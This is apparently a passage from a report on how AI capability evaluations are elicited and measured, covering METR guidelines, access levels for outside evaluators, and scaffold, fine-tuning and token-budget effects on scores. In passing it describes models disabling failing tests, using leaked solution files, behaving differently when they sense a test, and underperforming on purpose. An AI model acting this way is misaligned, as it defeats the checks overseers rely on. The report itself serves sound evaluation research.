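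How much this rule achieves depends on how the failures are distributed among causes. If five causes account for 77 of the imaginary team's 97 baseline failures, the rule covers most of them, but if there are 20 causes of about equal size, it covers only about a quarter. METR doesn't explain why it chose five, and a team that stops there should list the causes it didn't address.

The team then freezes the set-up by saving the exact prompts, code and settings. If the team rewrites a prompt after seeing the test results, the test tasks have become development tasks and it needs new test tasks. METR's repairs are an exception to this rule, defensible only while they stay general, such as restoring the missing instructions. A hint about the solution would turn a failure into a success that the model didn't achieve on its own.

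### Forty test tasks, four possible scores

The team now runs its frozen set-up on the 40 test tasks. The model solves 18 and fails 22, and after reading the transcripts the team judges that 6 of the 22 failures are spurious. It could report any of these scores:

| What the team does with the 6 spurious failures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them as failures | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Drops those tasks | 18 of 34 | 53% |
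| Repairs the fault and reruns them, and 4 succeed | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Counts all 6 as successes | 24 of 40 | 60% |

If the danger threshold is 50%, the raw score is below it and the other three are above it. The model is the same in every row, so a reader who sees only "45%" or only "60%" can't tell how much of the figure comes from the team's decision. The team should publish both scores, with the number of repairs and the reason for each.

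Counting all six as successes is the cautious choice when estimating an upper bound, because it avoids underestimating the model on those tasks. But the resulting 60% is no longer a reliable lower bound, since the model has demonstrated only 45% and might have failed some of the six tasks even without the fault. Rerunning them gives better evidence than assuming success, though it takes more work and gives those tasks a second attempt that the other failures didn't get.

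The 15-point range between the lowest and highest scores in the table is about as large as the uncertainty from having only 40 tasks. A 95% confidence interval around the raw score runs from about 31% to 60%. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 40% to 50%, but the range would still be 15 points.

### Reading the transcripts

METR asks evaluators to read every test run in which the model scored below the best possible score and to record why. An outside reviewer can then check that each remaining failure was either a real failure or a tradeoff. The reviewer can also check that the team had tried to fix that type of failure, had never seen it during development, or had already addressed the five largest causes of failure.

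Reading every transcript soon becomes impractical. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from its automated tests, many of them dozens of printed pages long, and found refusals, tool-use faults and failures typical of particular models. Reading that many at ten minutes each would take one person about six months of full-time work. The International Network therefore recommends using language models to scan transcripts, but only after people have labelled a sample and checked that the scanner agrees with them.

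Evaluators have to read successful runs too. The Network warns that a model may find the answers online, disable a test that its program fails, or come across a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It also wants evaluators to report any run in which the model writes that it seems to be in a test, since it might behave differently in real use. (Deliberate underperformance comes later.)

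METR makes it harder to discard a success than to repair a failure. Evaluators who suspect that a model has memorised a task need specific evidence to exclude it, such as long passages copied from a published solution, and not just a surprisingly high score. If they suspect another fault, they may change and rerun the task only if it has a clear bug or if people who repeat it now find it much easier than before. A developer may want a low score so that it can release its model, and it could otherwise get one by declaring enough successes invalid.

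METR looks for red flags in the pattern of results as well as in single tasks. On a task marked out of ten, scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 would suggest unclear instructions, occasional crashes or lucky guesses. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. A model that fails easy tasks may need more elicitation, while one that solves some of the hardest may have been able to guess the answers. If exclusions and reruns substantially lower the total score, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

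A development score far above the test score suggests that the set-up fits only the development tasks. The imaginary team solved 51% of its development tasks and 45% of its test tasks before repairs. With 40 test tasks, that 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. A fall from 80% to 45% would be alarming, and METR would want the team to try a less specialised set-up to see whether the tuning had made the model worse at the test tasks.

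### The final declaration, and what METR does now

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover gains from future elicitation. METR would ideally check both claims later by having a second team try to raise the score and by comparing the forecast with what agents eventually achieved. If the second team raised the score from 60% to 85% with a known technique, the first declaration would have been wrong.

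These guidelines were informed guesses, and METR had not yet used them for a full evaluation. It also hadn't confirmed by experiment that its types of failure are distinct or that they respond to fixes as it expected. It recommended trying the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4, but it hadn't yet worked out what score to expect.

METR's best-known results are now estimates of each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some very old ones would have needed large changes to the scaffold, which shows how hard it is to keep the same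 set-up across model generations.

METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a new horizon figure of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its results, so it covers chance variation in which tasks are in the set, but not the chance that someone else's scaffold would do better, which was the subject of the 2024 declaration. The estimate also depends on the analysis after the test. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

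### What outside evaluators need from a developer

A developer can carry out all these steps on its own model, but an outside team can do only what the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it, and how long they have. It proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

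| Level | Access to the model | Information (examples) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read outputs, use a helpful-only version, see the model's raw reasoning, switch filters on and off | System prompt, available tools, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune on the evaluators' own data, change how the model picks its words, see the probability of each word | Settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
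| AL3, "white-box" | See and change the model's internal workings, fine-tune towards any goal | Design of the developer's scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is enough for most of the work on prompts, tools and scaffolds. METR's first step, basic fine-tuning, requires at least AL2, so for an outside team with only AL1, the developer would have to do the fine-tuning and describe it.

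Evaluators can save effort on some tests if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an estimate from ten attempts will typically fall between about 15% and 45%, and reducing the typical error to 3 points takes more than 200 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probability of each answer can read off the 30% directly. This doesn't work for a 32-step attack on a network, where success depends on a long series of actions and on how the network responds.

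Time is often the tightest limit. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that went wrong. They then have to skip much of the repair work that METR's method depends on. But with a longer period, the developer may still be changing the model, and evaluators may end up testing a version that is never released.

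Developers have reasons to limit access, since word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator's notes on getting past a filter would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements and keeping the weights on the developer's own servers would reduce these risks enough to make AL2 possible today. They found no case of outsiders testing a closed model with AL3 access, but they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements. Their claim that the three levels match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code is an interpretation, because the Code doesn't spell out what those standards require.

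Developers can also share less than their full results. OpenAI, for instance, once confirmed to METR that its internal findings didn't contradict METR's. This gives some reassurance, but it doesn't show how much better OpenAI's best set-up performed.

### What a reader needs in order to interpret a score

The imaginary team could briefly report that it tested a named, dated, helpful-only version of the model through the developer's own service, with filters off and reasoning effort at its highest setting. The model had a command line, a file for notes, and 2 million tokens for its single attempt at each task. It solved 18 of 40 unseen tasks (45%), or 22 (55%) after the team fixed software faults in six runs and repeated those runs. The team had tried four set-ups, including one with web search that did not improve results.

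Each detail rules out a different misreading. Without the token budget, a reader can't tell whether the model couldn't do the task or ran out of tokens. Some evaluators report a curve of scores at different budgets. The number of attempts also matters, because a score of 45% alone doesn't show how the model would do with more tries. If the model had a 45% chance on every task and the attempts were independent, it would solve about 95% of the tasks at least once in five tries. If it always solved the same 45% of tasks and never the others, five tries would still give 45%.

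According to the International Network, different models may need different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance, but evaluators should grade all the models' answers the same way. If a language model does the grading, people should check a sample of its marks. The Network also asks evaluators to keep the complete transcripts and the exact version of the code so that others can investigate a surprising result.

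Most academic papers report far less than this. *Frontier Lag*, the audit mentioned earlier, began with 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT". A language model used the titles and abstracts to select 18,574 papers that evaluated a named model, and two people independently coded a sample as a check. The audit compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, it subtracts the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model then available to the public.

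In the 12,668 papers where the audit could calculate it, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Its size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full give the date of their tests. For the rest, the audit assumes testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a known test date and a scored model, the median is 3.52, but these papers aren't typical of the field, since medical papers give a date much more often than coding papers. The audit is much better evidence that researchers usually test models behind the frontier than it is for any particular size of gap.

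This gap also differs from the elicitation gap defined earlier, because it depends on which model the researchers chose and not on how good their set-up was. The audit's evidence on elicitation comes from what the papers disclose. Of the full papers that tested a model able to reason at length before answering, 21.2% state whether this ability was switched on. Only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools state whether it had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) report every setting that applied to their model, though the share reached 3% among papers from 2026. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit proposes a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, which would let readers see which set-up produced a failure, but only a new test with a better set-up could show whether the model would still fail.

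## How much do scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning change the measured score?

Several teams have tested the same model with different set-ups, and the gains range from nothing measurable to 63 percentage points. The gains are largest when the first set-up left out something the model needed, such as the commands for a program it had to use. They are usually much smaller when the developer has already trained the model to work as an agent and the set-up lets it run commands and see the results.

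### Two early measurements

A gain of 10 points on a maths test is hard to compare with one on a general knowledge test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts each gain into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve the score as much as the technique does. If a model trained with compute *C* scores 50% with a technique, and a similar model needs compute *C′* to score 50% without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

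Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, so that it also reasons before it answers. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, this prompt improved the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both versions on the same 780 billion tokens, so the larger one used about nine times as much training compute (540/62). The prompt was therefore equivalent to at least a ninefold increase in training compute. It required no further training, but it used up to ten times as much inference compute per question.

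The gain from a technique depends heavily on the task. Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translator and two other tools. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. It showed no significant improvement on translation, despite having the translator.

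Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. They took their data from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. The measure is meaningless when a model can't do the task at all without the technique, as with the simulated network attack in plain chat. Many of the models they studied are now very old, and even in 2023 they found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation for chain-of-thought prompting with newer models.

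In March 2024 METR published an experiment that measured the gains from the developer's post-training separately from those an outside team could add afterwards. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions. The first scaffold simply gave the model a command line and Python. With this scaffold, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before any post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR gives the gain as 26 points, presumably because it calculated the difference before rounding.

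METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing the web, editing files and viewing images. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a copy fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose the best one. The score rose from 30% to 38%, each with a margin of error of 6 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about three times as much as these scaffold changes, and about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most advanced scaffold.

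The 26 points may be too high because METR spent only a day or two improving the raw model's prompt. METR also included some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed on at least part of them, which can exaggerate differences between agents near that level. The 8 points may be too low, since the team could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service and left several obvious techniques untried. METR expected substantial room for further improvement. It also found that two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model.

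### Five models, each in three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes a later, larger experiment that tested five 2026 models on GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web, reading files and calculating. Each model was to attempt 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, three times each in each of three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 planned runs. Starace published the design and predictions before collecting any data.

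The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. In the second, which I call the rated scaffold, the model plans, acts and then rates its own answer, starting again if the rating is poor. In the third, the planned scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the scores on the harder questions, excluding runs that failed because of a particular software fault.

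| Model | ReAct | Rated scaffold | Planned scaffold | Gap across all three | Gap between rated and planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 1 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 11 points |
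| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 4 points |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap across all three scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It was not true on the harder questions, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap.

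But the scaffolds didn't have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser the model had to operate itself, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus therefore combines the effects of the tools and the scaffold's design. The rated and planned scaffolds had identical tools, and Starace considers them the clean comparison. The gap between them falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, much as predicted. Gemini, also a frontier model, doesn't fit the pattern because its gap was 11 points. The experiment shows that a scaffold and its tools together can make a large difference to a strong model, but it is weak evidence that strong models depend on the scaffold's design.

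Only 5,907 of the 6,255 runs finished, and all the missing ones involved Claude models. Most failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the testing software couldn't handle. If these runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus is 14 points instead of 28. If all 43 runs that Opus lost to this fault in the rated scaffold had succeeded, the gap would be about 31. The table leaves them out, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. They may have been harder than average, because the fault appeared after the software had cut earlier web addresses from the model's context, which is more likely in longer runs.

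Starace planned to test the models with reasoning on but turned it off to control the cost. A model that reasons at length before acting may do much of its own planning, so the planning scaffolds might help it less. The answers to the questions are public, so some models may have seen them in training. One independent researcher did the study, though the published code should make it easier for others to repeat.

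No scaffold was best for every model. On the harder questions, the three Claude models scored highest with the rated scaffold, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored highest with the planned one. A team that used only the planned scaffold would have measured Haiku 26 points below its best score. Gemini with the planned scaffold had the highest score on these questions and the lowest cost, about $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with the rated scaffold.

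### From 0% to 63% with better instructions

Some models fail mainly because they lack instructions for using their tools. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, using OpenClaw, a scaffold that connects models to such services. On 20 ordinary office tasks, the models succeeded 0–8% of the time without extra instructions and 39–63% of the time with them. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 63%.

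The instructions had two parts, "skills" and a general prompt. The skills were files that explained the commands for each service, with more detailed reference pages that the model could open when needed. The general prompt gave ten rules, such as processing every item on a list instead of only the first few. Li and colleagues wrote the rules after analysing 1,200 runs from an earlier trial. Without the skills, the models made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands that didn't exist. Between 39% and 65% of the runs without either kind of help ended within three steps. Li and colleagues call these low scores an "information floor" because they reflect the models' lack of information more than their ability.

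Either the command files or the general rules alone raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to roughly 55–60%, and adding the other brought little more. Evaluators therefore can't estimate the combined gain by adding the separate gains. The models also often succeeded with the general rules but without the command files, so missing commands can't fully explain the low scores.

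The gains may be smaller on other tasks because Li and colleagues refined the instructions on the same tasks they used for the final scores, without a separate test set. They also had few tasks, so the 95% interval for Opus's 63% is wide, from 42% to 82%. On 24 other tasks designed to tempt the models into harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential data, the instructions raised the rate of those actions from 0–4% to 7–23%. The models had looked safe without the instructions largely because they could do little.

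Older results from WebArena, a test in which models carry out tasks on copies of real websites, show a similar change. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent software, lists GPT-4o at 13.1% with no specialised web scaffold and 54.6% with the best one. These scores come from different teams, so the gap may be partly due to differences in prompts and search budgets.

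### Commercial coding agents and simple scaffolds

Companies have put much more work into their coding agents than most evaluators can put into a scaffold, so Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex might do much better than an evaluator's own software. METR tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by comparing Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. Triframe is a more complicated scaffold than ReAct, in which one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

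METR estimated the 50% time horizon of each combination of model and scaffold, then repeatedly resampled the results to see which scaffold had the longer horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex may have been worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary estimate.

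Claude Code and Codex may have done little to improve scores because companies design them for users who check the work and reply, and the test had no such user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more. Opus in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it instead of trying another approach.

This test doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good. The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon is so wide that the test could easily miss a moderate difference. METR also thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve the commercial agents. METR's own scaffolds had a slight advantage in the comparison, because preliminary results suggested that Opus did better with ReAct than with Triframe and that the opposite was true for GPT-5.

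Results collected by Guo and colleagues seem at first to show that newer models depend less on the scaffold. The table gives the lowest and highest scores listed for each model on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix 500 real bugs in software projects. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives the share of failures under the weakest scaffold that the strongest one removed.

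| Model | Scaffolds listed | Lowest to highest score | Spread | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2–38.8% | 15.6 points | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6–53.6% | 20.0 points | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 52.8–63.7% | 10.9 points | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 64.9–72.7% | 7.8 points | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 76.8–80.9% | 4.1 points | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 74.2–76.2% | 2.0 points | 8% |

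The spread in points is much smaller for newer models, but they also have less room to improve, since a model that already solves 77% of the tasks can't gain 30 points. The share of failures removed stays close to a fifth for four of the six models. It is lower for Gemini 3 Pro, but that row has only two scaffolds. The lowest score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated June 2024 and may belong to an older version of the model; without it, the spread is under 5 points. Different teams produced these scores with different settings, so we can't tell from the table whether newer models are less sensitive to their scaffolds.

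More complex scaffolds didn't reliably score higher. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python scored 76.8%, less than a percentage point below OpenHands, a much larger system that adds file editing and web browsing.

Scores still vary widely between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model completes tasks at a command line. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, and the median spread was 13.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% with Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% with the TongAgents scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with Claude Code and 76.4% with the Meta-Harness scaffold. In both cases the developer's own scaffold had the lowest score, so an evaluator can't assume it will give the model's highest measured score.

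These are public leaderboard results, and each team chose its own prompts and what to submit. Some scaffolds also used far more computation than others. Meta-Harness had a median input of 755,000 tokens per attempt with Opus 4.6, compared with 79,000 for a plainer scaffold that scored 62.9%. Part of Meta-Harness's advantage may come from its larger token budget.

### Why some gains are large and others small

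A scaffold can give a model something it lacks or help it make better use of what it has. The first can raise the score much more. Suppose a model completes none of a set of tasks because it doesn't know the right commands, but would complete 60% if it did. Explaining the commands adds 60 points. If a better scaffold then removes a fifth of the remaining failures, it adds only 8 points, bringing the score to 68%. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and the order of the changes determines which one seems to matter more.

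The *CLAWSBENCH* results fit this explanation well. Without extra instructions, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 30% of the tasks in Codex and 1% in OpenClaw, because Codex included descriptions of useful tools. With the full instructions, the two scaffolds differed by no more than 6 points, and the same was true of the other developers' scaffolds that Li and colleagues tested. In the GAIA experiment, the gap for Opus was similarly large when the scaffolds had different tools and almost disappeared when they had the same ones.

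The developer's training also affects the score. Raw GPT-4 did badly in METR's simple scaffold even though it could run commands. OpenAI's post-training made it much better at using the scaffold, which left fewer problems for METR's later changes to fix. By 2026, developers were increasingly training models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, according to Guo and colleagues. This may be why a simple loop matched Claude Code in METR's later test.

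Scaffolds that give a model the same basic tools can still produce different scores. Every scaffold on Terminal-Bench lets the model use a command line, yet a modern model's score varies by 15–20 points between scaffolds. Haiku's score on the harder GAIA questions doubled between two scaffolds with the same tools. But a bad scaffold can also cause such a gap. Haiku did worse with the planned scaffold than with plain ReAct, perhaps because it wrote poor plans before it had seen any results. An evaluator already using ReAct would have gained 19 points by switching to the best scaffold, rather than the full 26-point spread.

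Evaluators should check that the model has the tools and instructions it needs before they compare ways of organising its work (scaffolds). Otherwise, a low score may be almost meaningless. Once they have made this check and tried several scaffolds, a later gain of 60 points seems unlikely on similar tasks, but gains of 10 or 20 points are common enough that their safety margin should allow for them.

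### What fine-tuning might still add

The 2026 experiments on GAIA, *CLAWSBENCH* and METR's time horizon tasks changed the software and instructions around the models but not their weights, so they can't show how much more a current model would gain from fine-tuning. METR's 26-point gain shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but it was measured between a raw model and one that OpenAI had prepared for public use. A current public model already includes its developer's post-training, so repeating the same kind of training would probably add much less.

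METR thought that fine-tuning for a narrow purpose might still bring easy improvements in dangerous fields, because a developer may have trained a model thoroughly on coding but hardly at all on the laboratory work that a biological threat would require. METR's own fine-tuning can't settle the question, because OpenAI's service allowed only training on example answers and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. Someone with the full weights could also use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success.

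Evaluators can't assume that a large fine-tuning gain in one field will carry over to another. In an older study, Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early version that followed instructions, improved performance on instruction-following tests more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have. The same fine-tuning gave no gain on many other language tests.

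Many organisations could afford the compute for fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute. At that price, these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Staff, data and failed attempts would add to the cost, and an actor would still need the weights or a service that allows the training. A safety margin based only on scaffold experiments could be far too small if an actor has stolen the weights, so evaluators need evidence from fine-tuning in the relevant field to cover that case.

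## How much does more computation at test time change it?

Even with the right tools and a good scaffold, a model may run out of tokens before it finishes a task. Raising the token budget well above the usual level adds about 12 percentage points to the average score on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others. On long hacking tasks, it can allow a model to regularly complete tasks that it would otherwise always fail.

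### Four ways to spend more tokens

The simplest way to use more computation at test time is to let one attempt run for longer. The model can then check its work, notice a mistake and go back to fix it. This helps most when the task gives it something to check against, such as a program that either runs or crashes.

A long attempt soon fills the context window, so many scaffolds use context compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the record with a summary and continues from there. A model that can read only 200,000 tokens at once can therefore use 100 million in one attempt. The model rereads its context at every step and each reading counts towards the budget, so 1,000 steps with 100,000 tokens of context add up to 100 million.

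Evaluators can also let the model submit several answers within one attempt, with or without telling it whether each one was right.

Finally, evaluators can divide the budget among separate attempts. A budget of 10 million tokens allows one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million each. Ten attempts give the model more chances to succeed, but if the task takes at least 3 million tokens, all of them will fail.

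### Nearly 24,000 attempts at five benchmarks

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested all four methods. Its main experiment used three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The five benchmarks were FrontierMath (advanced maths problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), TerminalBench (the command-line tasks described earlier), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a grader scores against doctors' criteria). Each model made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, for a total of 23,880 attempts.

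In half of the attempts, the model received feedback after every submission on whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. It could submit up to 999 times, but the software stopped the attempt if the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

The paper also uses earlier results from two of AISI's hacking tests, in which the models always received feedback. Ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which require exploiting a weakness in a small system to find hidden text. Five models tried The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. In total, the paper covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. The token budget per attempt ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones.

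The main experiment used only a version of ReAct, so a model that did not improve with more tokens there might still do so with a better scaffold.

### How to read a success curve

A cumulative success curve gives the average score at every token budget up to the largest one tested. For attempt *i*, let *sᵢ* be the best score it reached and *κᵢ* the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. At budget *t*, the attempt counts as *sᵢ* if *κᵢ* ≤ *t*, and as zero otherwise. The curve averages these values over all attempts.

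Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, each with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 2 million, 4 million and 9 million tokens, and two fail. The curve of success rate against token limit is at zero below 2 million, then rises to 20% at 2 million, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 9 million. An evaluator with a limit of 5 million would have reported 40%.

The curve can never fall, because a right answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

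To find out whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget, *B*, the paper calculates its slope there. If *y*(*B*) is the score at that budget, the slope is

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For a model that scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The score was still rising when the test stopped, so 43% is not the model's maximum. If the slope stayed the same, the model would reach 53% at 100 million tokens, but the curve could also flatten just after 10 million.

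The paper treats a curve as nearly flat when its slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. This threshold is so low that, with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to put a curve above it.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model's score had leveled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off early, while the newer models generally kept improving.

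### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual published budget with scores at the larger budget the researchers tested. The last column, calculated from the others, adjusts for how much they raised the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
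| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations across the models. If so, some models probably gained almost nothing on FrontierMath while others gained more than 20 points. That benchmark had only 12 tasks, all public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

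TerminalBench seems insensitive to the budget only because the researchers raised its budget by little more than a third. Its gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks vary widely, and the table uses the highest, while many evaluators stop at about 1 million tokens or less. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't make clear whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase.

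HealthBench scores hardly changed when test-time computation increased 625-fold. This may be because the answers depend on medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks, and the models have no way to check their answers. Other possible explanations in the paper are that the scaffold didn't suit the benchmark or that the grader couldn't recognise further improvement.

More computation improves results more on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the danger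 threshold were 20%, that model would be below it at the smaller budget but might exceed it at the larger one.

### Second answers and separate attempts

The next table shows how many points the models gained over their first answer by resubmitting, and how many they gained when the researchers split the largest budget into ten short attempts instead of using it for one long attempt.

| Benchmark | Resubmitting without feedback | Resubmitting with feedback | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
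|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, even when the model got no feedback on its earlier answers. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Someone asking the exam's questions in real life would have no answer key, so they may not get the full 25-point gain. Programmers and hackers can often get the same feedback by running the code.

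Most of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench came within three submissions. After that, the models usually repeated themselves. Few unsuccessful attempts on these two benchmarks ran out of tokens, compared with more than a third on TerminalBench. On TerminalBench, models needed 14 submissions to get 90% of the gain without feedback but only 5 with it, perhaps because feedback let them change their approach sooner.

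HealthBench scores rose about 14 points with resubmission but barely changed with a larger budget. Writing several medical answers takes few tokens, so the model can probably do it within the usual budget. The paper also measures the gain from resubmission on a pass-or-fail version of the score, where a small improvement can turn a fail into a pass.

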